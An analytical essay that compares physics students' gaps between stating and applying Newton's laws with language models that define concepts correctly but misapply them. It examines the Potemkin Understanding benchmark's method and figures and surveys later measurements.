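# Human gaps between knowing and doing as a baseline for judging incoherence in language models

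## What a knowing–doing gap is, and why people serve as the yardstick

A knowing–doing gap is a failure to apply a principle, rule or definition that the same person or system has stated correctly. Physics teachers see this with Newton's third law, under which a body that pushes on another is pushed back with equal force. Mazur (2007), in *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, reports that after a couple of months of instruction all students can recite the law, yet many firmly believe that when a heavy truck and a light car collide, the truck pushes harder on the car than the car pushes back. When Mazur gave a Harvard class a test with questions of this sort, one student asked whether to answer according to the teaching or "by the way I think about these things".

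Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show a gap that looks much the same. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of four rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when asked about them afterward, it said they did not rhyme.

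Some researchers take such a failure as proof that the model does not understand what it states. Whether that follows depends on how people perform on the same or an equivalent task (the human baseline).

### The argument from gaps to a lack of understanding

Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. The model states the principle correctly.
2. The model fails to apply it.
3. No person who could state the principle would fail so.
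4. Therefore the model does not understand the principle.

Mancoridis and colleagues write that GPT-4o's mix of right and wrong answers about rhyme is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". The lay summary of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* adds that models fail simpler tasks that anyone with true understanding would find easy. More than a year later, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the point with the same rhyme-scheme example. In a conversation reported in The Decoder's *Gary Marcus calls the belief in LLM understanding*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argues that models repeat the rules of chess but cannot play by them because they have no internal sense of the board. Marcus does not explicitly compare models with people, but his example relies heavily on that comparison.

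A transcript of the model's answers can establish the first two premises, but the premise about people is empirical and needs observations of people.

Mancoridis and colleagues formalize the argument by defining an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant string of text (such as a possible definition or example) as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can hold, which includes only some of the conceivable ones. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any *f* in *F*<sub>h</sub> that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. By definition, then, a person who answers the keystone correctly has understood the concept. A model may hold interpretations outside *F*<sub>h</sub>, so it can pass the keystone and still go wrong elsewhere. Each such error is called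 a potemkin, after the sham Potemkin villages.

The definition does not guarantee that any particular set of questions is a keystone. In their main test, the potemkin benchmark, Mancoridis and colleagues use a single request as the keystone, to define the concept, and say that they "have faith" that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood haikus. They grant that a student who can give the quadratic formula may not have earned that trust before using it a few times. They offer a qualitative judgement on whether people would fail the application tasks too, along with a selection of errors that people typically would not make, but they did not test people on the same sequence of defining and applying.

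Mazur's students who recited Newton's third law but misjudged the truck had an interpretation that agreed with *f*\* on the definition and differed from it on an example. A correct definition is therefore not a keystone for the third law. It may still be one for the haiku, whose short rule anyone can check by counting syllables.

A critical LessWrong forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, calls the assumption about people obviously wrong, because students memorize definitions and stock problems to pass exams. It also criticizes the lack of a human baseline, but includes a guess that people would fail less often than the models. Mancoridis and colleagues found that the models misjudged about 28% of the examples they had to classify and failed 40% of the tasks that required writing or editing an example. The guess that people would fail less often is reasonable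 for haikus but not for forces.

If people show the same gap on the same task, the premise about people is false and the argument fails as it stands. A defender can still argue that anyone who can state a principle but cannot apply it does not understand it. Physics educators reason this way about their students, and Mazur says outright that many who recite Newton's third law do not understand it. By this rule, the model still does not understand the principle, but that no longer distinguishes it from people.

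If people who can state a principle almost never misapply it, the premise holds, but only for the concepts and population studied. It could hold for adults on rhyme and fail for first-year students on mechanics.

People may also show a different gap. For example, they may fail less often, on other items, or only until someone gives them a hint. The premise then narrows to the claim that no person would fail in this particular way. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why failing that way counts against understanding when failing the human way does not.

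Two terms distinguish these outcomes. A difference in kind is a gap that no person shows, or one with a different sort of cause. A difference in pattern is the same sort of gap with a different frequency, location, consistency or direction. For example, *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) compares people and models on a task that involves extending a grammatical pattern. People generalized in an all-or-nothing fashion and models did not, a contrast the study describes as both quantitative and qualitative. Behaviour alone can establish that this is a difference in pattern. Calling it a difference in kind would also require showing that no person behaves as the models do, or that the models' behaviour has a different sort of cause.

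### Why people, and what the comparison assumes

Researchers measure models against people largely because they test models with exams written for people, such as school and university papers, medical examinations and mathematics competitions. A student's high mark is informative because examiners know roughly how students succeed and fail. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes this point about tests of whether someone can track another person's beliefs, which support conclusions about that ability only given plausible assumptions about the mechanisms people use to pass them. Other yardsticks exist, such as logical consistency alone, but the argument above appeals to people, so facts about people have to settle it.

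The comparison also has to allow for the difference between competence, which is what a person or system is able to do, and performance, which is what they do under given test conditions. Psychologists use this distinction to question both successes and failures, since a good score may come from a trick and a bad one from tiredness or a confusing question. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that researchers apply it to language models almost exclusively to discount successes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) connects this with what the philosopher Cameron Buckner called "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. A critic who expects near-perfect scores from a model but dismisses the same errors in people as slips has assumed that the model is less competent, not shown it. Counting both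 sets of errors under matched conditions avoids this problem and doesn't require anyone to excuse the model's errors.

### How researchers question a model, and how they question a student

A language model is a program that has learned from large collections of text to predict how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are chunks of characters that may be whole words or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it then samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers on different tries, so one wrong answer doesn't show whether the model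 errs one time in a hundred or nearly every time.

Separate queries to a language model share no memory unless someone copies the earlier exchange into the later one. This matters for tests of incoherence, meaning conflicting answers from one person or model about the same concept. Mancoridis and colleagues ask a model to produce an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then ask in a separate query whether that example fits the concept. The second query doesn't indicate who wrote the example. A person doing the same task would usually remember writing it, and might stand by it for that reason.

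Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them further for this, and Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that it improves performance on tasks involving logic. An answer given without these steps is closer to a student's snap answer than to a written solution, so a fair report of a result has to say how much working the test allowed.

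For students, the standard instrument is the concept inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic concepts whose wrong options, or distractors, come from common student errors. *Applying a resources framework* (2007) reproduces a group of items from one such test in which a car and a much heavier truck collide. The options include that the truck exerts the greater force, that the car does, that both exert the same force, and that neither exerts any force and the car "gets smashed simply because it's in the way". The distractors make the test diagnostic, because a student who believes that heavier things push harder will find that belief among the options. Choosing it is evidence of a misconception, a wrong idea that many learners share and that survives teaching.

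### Six points on which gaps can be compared

A model's knowing–doing gap may resemble a person's in some respects but not others. Six respects are worth checking: how often the gap occurs, which items fail, how consistent it is on repetition, its direction, how it responds to hints, and what causes it.

The frequency of a knowing–doing gap should be measured by the conditional failure rate, which is the share of application questions failed among cases where the principle was first stated correctly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) counts this way. The models it tests read a record in which a source reports the opposite of every result. In cases where Qwen models correctly said that the source was lying, they still took its report at face value more than 80% of the time when asked separately which of two new options would pay.

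Human figures rarely come in this form, but they sometimes allow an estimate. Hestenes (1998), in *Who needs Physics Education Research!?*, writes that in a typical university course nearly 80% of students could state Newton's third law at the start, while the Force Concept Inventory, the best-known test of its type, showed that fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. Even if everyone in that 15% could state the law at the start, about 65 of every 80 students who could state it, or four in five, did not fully understand it. This estimate assumes that the same students took both tests and that none forgot the law in between. Full understanding is also a stricter standard than a right answer to one question, so the figure is not directly comparable with the one for Qwen, but it does show that the human rate can be far from zero.

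Two groups can fail equally often but on different questions. Among introductory students in *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013), 40% still answered a question about a truck and car colliding wrongly after teaching, compared with 27% for one in which a car pushes a truck. The same law governs both, so the setting of a question affects who gets it right. For models, the wording of the answer can matter too. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly in 51% of cases when the solution was a probable sentence, but in only 13% when it was an improbable one. This looks unlike anything in the physics students, but people also guess likely words from context, so we would have to test people on the same codes to learn how different the models are.

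Consistency on repetition concerns whether the same question produces the same error again. Mancoridis and colleagues expect human errors to be consistent. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Errors that appear on some tries but not others would suggest random sampling or conflicting notions of the concept, more than a settled wrong idea. Models' errors can also be consistent, at least from one problem to the next. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), poker-playing agents wrote out a correct rule for when to fold, call or raise and then sometimes announced a move that broke it. Of 218 such errors, 99.5% were overly cautious, with the agent calling, checking or folding when its own rule implied a raise. The rule and the move appeared in the same answer, so a lack of memory between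 queries cannot explain these errors. A second model made a different mix of errors, so one model's gap should not be taken to represent all models.

The direction of a gap is which half is missing, the stating or the doing. The rhyme and truck cases are stating without doing, but people also do without stating, as when someone gives good examples of a concept but cannot define it. Both are dissociations, meaning success on one task and failure on another that was thought to draw on the same knowledge. A test that starts by asking for a definition and drops everyone who gets it wrong, as the potemkin benchmark does, can detect only stating without doing.

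A hint can show whether someone lacks a piece of knowledge or has it but isn't using it. *U-Shaped development of Newtonian concepts* (2010) describes a student who did not recognize Newton's third law by name, yet stated it clearly and insisted that it was universal. The student applied it to a new device only when the interviewer pointed to the relevant interaction, and later named a friction force with no partner. Prompts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In *ChatGPT as a tool for honing teachers' Socratic dialogue skills* (2024), the early chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 was challenged about a car pushing a truck whose engine was off. It affirmed that the third law still held, but argued that a truck without a running engine cannot push back equally, and changed its answer to say that the car exerts the greater force. A comparison of hints has to separate prompts that direct attention to the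 principle from prompts that only signal doubt, since a model or an anxious student may change an answer just because it was doubted.

Cause is the hardest to establish and matters most, because a different sort of cause is enough to make a difference in kind. The error about the truck has a well-supported explanation. *Connecting Three Pivotal Concepts in K-12 Science State Standards* (2016) traces it to students confusing force with acceleration. The forces are equal, but the lighter car accelerates more and suffers more damage, and students take the damage as a sign of a larger force.

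Some authors infer from how models work that their gaps have different causes from human ones. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists seven structural differences, including that people draw on remembered episodes and intuitive physics, while models draw only on statistical associations. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, argues in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that models often match human answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The evidence includes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated news sources and justified their ratings. The people's justifications referred to facts and experience, while the models' reflected patterns of wording. But a written justification, from a person or a model, does not necessarily describe what produced the rating.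 Whether the causes differ also depends on the level of description. Brains and computer chips always differ, so at that level every gap in a model would differ in kind from a human one, whatever anyone measured. At a more abstract level, a student and a model might share a cause, such as having memorized a formula without connecting it with cases.

Researchers can at least look inside a model for evidence. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, reading the internal activity of a small Qwen model, ranked a random hazardous medical case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazardous cases. These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other, as the study does, doesn't clearly show how large the gap is. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the model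 uses the information, but does make it less likely that the model failed because nothing inside it distinguished the cases.

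## Language models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

Mancoridis and colleagues begin by asking why a good mark on a few dozen exam questions convinces most people that a student understands a subject, when the questions cover only a tiny part of it. They argue that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, which well-designed questions detect. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same questions may miss the errors.

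### When an exam for people is a valid test for a model

The table illustrates the framework with a made-up case. It lists four possible interpretations of "haiku" and shows whether three items are valid (1) or invalid (0) under each: the correct definition, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, and a poem with lines of five, eight and five.

| Interpretation | Correct definition | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem |
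|---|---|---|---|
| *f*\*, the correct one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Misremembers the rule as 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counts any three-line poem as a haiku | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Knows the rule but miscounts long lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reasoning runs:

1. Suppose that people hold only the top three interpretations, so that these make up *F*<sub>h</sub>.
2. Of these, only *f*\* accepts the definition. Anyone who accepts it must therefore hold *f*\*, which makes the definition a keystone. The 5-7-5 poem is not a keystone, because someone who counts any three-line poem as a haiku accepts it too.
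3. Models hold interpretations from their own set, *F*<sub>l</sub>. Suppose a model knows the rule but miscounts long lines. It passes the keystone and then accepts the 5-8-5 poem, and that verdict is a potemkin.
4. Keystones for people are therefore valid tests for models if *F*<sub>l</sub> = *F*<sub>h</sub>. A potemkin shows that the sets differ and that this keystone is not a valid test for models.

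The argument requires only that *F*<sub>l</sub> be a subset of *F*<sub>h</sub>, not that the two be equal, because a model restricted to human interpretations could pass the keystone only by holding *f*\*.

If the sets differed, exam scores would still predict performance on similar questions. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same pool. But we could no longer infer from the score how well the model uses the concept outside the exam, which is usually the reason for giving it.

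### The benchmark and its results

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define each concept. They themselves graded the 224 definitions and judged 94.2% of them correct. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are dated.

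When the model defined a concept correctly, it then did three kinds of task. In classification, it judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it wrote an example under constraints, such as one about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". In editing, it changed an example to make it fit or not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

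The share of these tasks that a model fails is its potemkin rate, which is a conditional failure rate. The published overall rates are 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. These numbers are not on the same scale. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the error on classification to make a rate of 1 mean chance performance:

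potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models misjudged 27.5% of the examples. The conference version of the paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44 in its main table but 0.55 in an appendix. The seven models' rates average 0.55, so 0.44 looks like a misprint.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to read. To undo it, the post halves all three rates and arrives at 20% for generation and editing. But only the classification rate was doubled, so the raw failure rate for generation and editing is 40%. For generation, each model wrote one example for each of nine game-theory concepts, and GPT-4o's rate was 0.78, or seven failures in nine. If that rate had been doubled, the actual count would be three and a half failures, which is impossible.

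Averaging the seven models within each domain, with classification converted back to raw error, gives a more uneven picture:

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Models judged games fairly well and constructed them badly, but the reverse was true for biases. It would be odd for the harder task to differ between domains if failure simply meant that the model lacked the concept. What the tasks require besides knowing the concept probably explains part of the difference.

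### What else the tasks measure

Take the request for a game with a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium in which Player 1 chooses the first action with probability 0.3. In such an equilibrium the players randomize, and neither can gain by changing strategy. Player 1's probabilities have to leave Player 2 indifferent between two actions. If Player 2's payoffs are *a* and *c* for one action and *b* and *d* for the other, depending on what Player 1 does, they must satisfy

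0.3*a* + 0.7*c* = 0.3*b* + 0.7*d*

Someone can know the definition and still get this wrong, especially without pencil and paper. Other prompts require a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated payoffs. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task they were scored on, while Claude 3.5 failed 22%. A failure may reflect trouble with the concept, the constraint or the arithmetic, and the potemkin rate does not distinguish among them. Game theory also dominates the editing result because it accounts for 630 of the 791 graded edits.

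Zhang (2025) argues in *Comprehension Without Competence* that models often state correct principles without reliably applying them because they fail to carry out the computation, not because they lack access to the knowledge. A student who sets up an equilibrium equation correctly and then makes a mistake in the algebra has a similar problem, and few teachers would say that this student doesn't know what an equilibrium is.

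A different problem with the psychological biases is that the answer key may be wrong. To test classification, Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmIOverreacting, where people describe a quarrel or a worry and ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed each of two biases, and the majority decided. The LessWrong critic says this "sounds like a joke". Real posts are reasonable test material, since biases occur in ordinary life, but many of these posts have no clear answer.

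In one post, a 19-year-old man writes that his girlfriend keeps her phone turned away from him, that she seems suspicious, and that he keeps thinking he isn't good enough for her. The psychologists had to say whether he shows naive cynicism, which is assuming that other people act from selfish or hidden motives while seeing oneself as objective. His suspicion that she is hiding something is evidence that he does, but he mostly blames himself. The majority answer of the three psychologists is treated as correct, so if they split two to one, a model that agrees with the one counts as having misapplied the concept.

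Claude 3.5's results also suggest a problem with the labels. It failed none of the generation or editing tasks on biases, which psychologists also graded, yet disagreed with the answer key on 31% of the Reddit judgments. The generation and editing samples had at most 11 responses each, so its true failure rate on those tasks could easily be above zero. Still, a model that can write two named biases into a story while avoiding a third, and can add a line of dialogue that introduces or removes a bias, probably has some practical understanding of them. It may have trouble recognizing biases in messy text, or it may read some posts differently from the psychologists. Measuring how often individual psychologists disagree with the majority would help distinguish these explanations.

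### A failure that people cannot show "by construction"

Mancoridis and colleagues write that potemkins reveal ways of understanding "that humans, by construction, cannot exhibit". This is true only because of how they define a keystone, so people who define a concept correctly and misapply it can never be counterexamples. Suppose someone can state the rule for haikus but miscounts long lines. That person holds the last interpretation in the haiku table, which now belongs to *F*<sub>h</sub>. Stating the rule no longer separates *f*\* from every human error, so it is no longer a keystone, and a model that makes the same mistake no longer shows a potemkin.

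The definition therefore provides no evidence about how people behave. Whether a correct definition of a slant rhyme or a Nash equilibrium is a keystone is an empirical question, and the benchmark had no human group. Its figures are sound as conditional failure rates, but calling the failures potemkins assumes, without a human test, that people who define these concepts correctly can also apply them. That assumption is not safe for every concept. Mathematics students, for example, sometimes quote a definition correctly and then ignore it.

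Mancoridis and colleagues write that no one can pass a well-designed game theory exam without understanding Nash equilibria. This is true by definition if an exam counts as well designed only when nobody can pass it without understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, instead treats it as common knowledge that someone might get perfect exam scores and still lack understanding. The paper takes understanding to be having a mental model of how things in a domain are connected.

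The formal framework also does not allow for slips. A function gives each string one fixed verdict, and a single wrong verdict makes *f* differ from *f*\*. Someone who understands haikus but miscounts one line when tired would therefore hold a wrong interpretation that passes the definition test. To keep the definition as a keystone, we would have to excuse that slip while counting a similar one against a model. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which examines arguments against attributing mental states to language models, points out that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capacity, in people or in models. Errors on more than a quarter of the examples are hardly isolated, so this objection weakens the definition of a potemkin more than it weakens the benchmark's results.

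Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate two of these worries. One is that a correct definition may be too weak a test of understanding. They simulated larger keystones that require a correct definition plus *k* correct classifications, then checked whether the model answered ten further questions about the concept correctly. The share of concepts "understood" in this sense rose from 0.19 with no classifications to 0.40 with four, a gain they call modest.

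However, a model that gets each question right 91% of the time, independently of the others, gets ten in a row right only about 39% of the time, so a success rate of 0.40 is compatible with fairly high accuracy on individual questions. Yes-or-no questions also make weak keystones, since a model that guesses gets four in a row right one time in sixteen. The simulation does suggest that testing models with a definition and a few classifications leaves many of their errors undetected, but it is unknown how many errors the same test would miss in people.

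The other worry is that people would fail the tasks too. The paper gives examples in response, some of them convincing, of errors that people who understood the concept would not make. One model, when asked for a slant rhyme (a near rhyme with similar sounds), offered "glow" and "leather". GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then failed to give a possible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

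Other examples are less clear. One model had to add a line to a post so that the writer would clearly show the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you. In the model's line, the writer felt that all eyes were on them but knew that they probably weren't. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as an error, presumably because the writer doesn't believe the overestimate, but a reasonable person could write the same line. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate mistakes that people typically don't make, so the examples show that such mistakes exist but not what share of the failures they account for.

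### Models that disagree with their own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues tested for incoherence to find out whether models have a consistent but wrong idea of a concept or conflicting ones. Nine models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judged their own answers in separate queries.

The incoherence score is the share of cases in which a model's later judgment disagrees with its own example, doubled in the same way as the classification rate. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.64, and o3-mini the lowest, 0.03 in the later version of the paper, although the text gives the bottom of the range as 0.02. Before doubling, the rates were about 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for o3-mini. A blog post by the software security company Socket overlooks the doubling and takes 0.64 to mean that nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's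 outputs conflicted with its own definitions. The true share is half that, and the test compares the model's judgments with its examples, not its definitions.

The spread between models matters more than the average of 11%. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself in only 2% of cases, so frequent self-contradiction was not universal among language models even in early 2025. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself on 52% of its game-theory examples, no better than chance, but on only 22% in each of the other two domains.

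The scores on biases also bear on the disputed Reddit labels. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the psychologists on 41% of the Reddit judgments but never disagreed with itself about its own examples of biases. If its ideas of the biases had conflicted with each other, both tests should have shown some disagreement. More likely, it had a consistent idea of the biases that differed from the psychologists', or the posts were much harder to judge than its own examples.

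A model's output and its later judgment of that output can also disagree when the model has a single, consistent notion of the concept. Suppose a model tries to write a slant rhyme, fails, and later correctly says that the result isn't one. The test counts this as incoherence, although only the production went wrong. Similarly, someone who can't draw a convincing horse can usually see that the drawing is unconvincing. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that psychologists of language treat production and comprehension as related but separate abilities. It cites a study of more than 100,000 children in which comprehension typically came earlier and went further than production.

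GPT-4o wrote a failed rhyme and afterward recognized that it didn't rhyme, which fits this human order of recognition ahead of production. Other results show the reverse. In Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, the AI researcher Nouha Dziri describes experiments in which GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about AI-generated text and images. Dziri calls this a paradox because for people "understanding is a prerequisite" for generating correct text. A model that produces good examples and then fails to recognize them would thus be less like a person than one that produces bad examples and rejects them. The incoherence score combines these two cases, but researchers could separate them just by checking independently whether each generated example was correct.

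### An automated lower bound

Mancoridis and colleagues also designed a test to run on any subject without human graders. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. If the model answers correctly, it writes five new questions on the same concept and answers them. It then grades its answers in separate queries. Because a model might mark every answer correct, it also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and grades that too. The test counts a disagreement whenever the model grades an original answer as incorrect or an altered one as correct.

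In one of their examples, Claude correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that the two people are third cousins. When asked to grade this answer, Claude mistakenly marked it wrong. The brothers' parents are the great-great-grandparents of both people, so the two people are third cousins.

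The example shows why they call the result a lower bound. A model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake, either in the answer or in the rejection. If it approves a wrong answer, it has made two mistakes, and the test counts neither. The true number of errors should therefore be at least as high as the number of disagreements.

The overall score of 0.62 is also doubled, so the lower bound on the share of graded answers that involve an error is 31%. Some of that 31% may not be misunderstanding, because disagreements can have causes other than the concept. The grading prompt requires an answer to be completely correct, including the reasoning, so a strict grader might reject a right answer over a poorly worded step. An error meant to be subtle might also leave the answer correct, and a grader that rightly accepted it would still add to the count.

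Comparing the two tests gives another reason for caution. The table shows the raw share of disagreements in each.

| Model | Own examples | Own answers to new questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |

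GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 disagreed with their own examples far more often than the other models, but did relatively well on the new questions. The reverse was true of o3-mini. The LessWrong critic noticed that reasoning models were more coherent without having lower potemkin rates, and asked why. The tests differ in subject matter, difficulty and how strict the grading instructions are, any of which could explain this. Whatever the cause, the rankings should have been more similar if the models differed in a single underlying incoherence.

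### Newer measurements

The potemkin benchmark's data are public, but no one seems to have published a rerun on current models. Researchers have used other tasks to measure related gaps in models from 2025 and 2026.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested whether models can tell correct definitions from faulty ones. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a faulty version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure and training of a neural network, and the faulty version leaves out the neural network. Five models judged both sets: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

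Ejaz and colleagues expected models to score nearly perfectly on correct definitions and struggle with faulty ones. Instead, most of the models caught the faulty definitions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for invented reasons. Opus 4.6 tended to be too lenient, often noticing a problem and accepting the definition anyway, which is a small knowing–doing gap within a single answer. The rejections are harder to interpret, because a model may understand a term and still find its terse official definition incomplete. They matter for tests like the potemkin benchmark, which counts a model as knowing a definition once it has written a good one, because asking the model to judge a definition could give a different result.

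A study of cancer care comes closer to the gap between stating and doing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 treatment decisions, 1,586 from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. The models, released between June 2025 and April 2026, included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model had to give its reasoning and a final decision. A program with fixed rules scored the answers and flagged cases where the reasoning contained the right next step but the decision was not scored as correct.

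Zhang and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-action gap. It ranged from 3.1% of items for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus. They ran every model at a temperature of zero, which makes it choose the most probable token at each step, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the gap.

These percentages look much smaller than the potemkin rates, but they have a different denominator. They count the gap as a share of all items, including the many where the right step never appeared in the reasoning. A conditional failure rate would count only items where it did appear. We can estimate that rate by assuming that the reasoning contained the right step whenever the decision was correct, and that the gap was about as common on guideline items as on all items. Qwen 3.6-Plus got 31.8% of the guideline items right, which gives 9.1 / (9.1 + 31.8), or about 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview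 got 15.8% right, which gives about 16%. The two models are much closer on this measure than in the published figures.

Gemini's smaller gap doesn't mean it has better judgment, either. Zhang and colleagues found that it committed to a decision more readily than most of the models, often wrongly. On 20.9% of the guideline items, it either acted when it should have stopped for more information or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The seven more cautious models did so on 4.2% to 7.7% of the items, but they more often worked out the right option and then did not commit to it.

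Holding back is a failure to apply knowledge in some cases and may not be in others. Sometimes a model identified the genetic marker that decides between treatments, then listed several treatments without choosing one, which is a fairly clear failure to apply a stated principle. In other cases, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model mentioned the right one among them before asking for more information. Mentioning an option is weaker evidence of knowledge than stating a rule, so some of the gap may reflect real uncertainty about which option to choose.

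Two oncologists agreed with 93.1% of a sample of the program's verdicts on whether an answer was correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their agreement does not directly establish how accurately the program detected the right step in the reasoning. Doctors did not take the test under the same conditions, so the study does not measure how often a doctor would write down the right next step and then decide on something else.

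## Physics students who can state Newton's laws but misjudge forces

The potemkin benchmark had no human group, but researchers have spent forty years recording how people answer questions about principles of mechanics they have studied. Most of the data come from the Force Concept Inventory and the test it replaced. Researchers now also give the inventory to chatbots.

### A test built from students' own answers

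In *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*, Halloun and Hestenes (1985) describe a test they developed to measure what students believe about motion when they start a physics course and how much the course changes those beliefs. They developed it over three years with more than 1,000 students. Early versions asked for written answers. They used the answers that reflected the most common misconceptions as the wrong options in a multiple-choice version. Scores on the two versions were similar, so the options probably did not introduce ideas that students didn't already have.

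They also interviewed students who had taken the test. The students almost always repeated their answers, could usually give reasons for them, and did not easily change their minds, so wrong answers on this test are usually stable.

Hestenes then worked with two high-school physics teachers on an improved version. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a test that keeps about half of the earlier questions and is organized around six parts of the Newtonian concept of force: the description of motion, each of Newton's three laws, the addition of forces, and the kinds of force, such as friction and gravity. It also lists 28 misconceptions and the wrong options that suggest each one. The questions require no calculation. Hestenes and colleagues write that most physics professors at first find them too trivial to be informative, and are then shocked by how badly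 their own students do.

### The truck and the car

The table lists the five options in the question about the head-on collision between a truck and a car, the misconception Hestenes and colleagues connect with each, and the share of students who chose each option after a course. *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* reports these shares for about 900 students at the University of Pittsburgh.

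| Option | What choosing it suggests | Chosen after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| The truck exerts the greater force | Greater mass means greater force | 39% |
| The car exerts the greater force | No listed misconception | 1% |
| Neither exerts a force, and the car is simply in the way | Obstacles exert no force | 0% |
| The truck exerts a force on the car, but not the reverse | Greater mass means greater force | 0% |
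| Both exert the same force | Newton's third law | 60% |

Before the course, 73% chose the first option. Blind guesses would have spread across all five options, but 99% of these students chose either the right answer or the same wrong one.

Hestenes and colleagues explain the popular wrong answer by what they call the dominance principle. Students picture an interaction as a struggle in which the stronger side exerts more force. "Stronger" can mean heavier or more active, so the principle also explains a mistake that the idea about mass alone does not. After teaching, 48% of the Pittsburgh students said that a small car pushing a broken-down truck and speeding up exerts more force than the truck, although the car is lighter. Of 25 physics graduate students who took the test, 24% gave the same wrong answer.

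### How much teaching changes the answers

Halloun and Hestenes compared four professors who taught the same course from the same textbook. One stressed definitions and logical structure, another had won awards for lectures full of demonstrations, a third spent much of the time solving problems, and the fourth was teaching introductory physics for the first time and followed the book. All four classes improved by the same small amount. Even students who earned an A averaged only about 75% on the test at the end.

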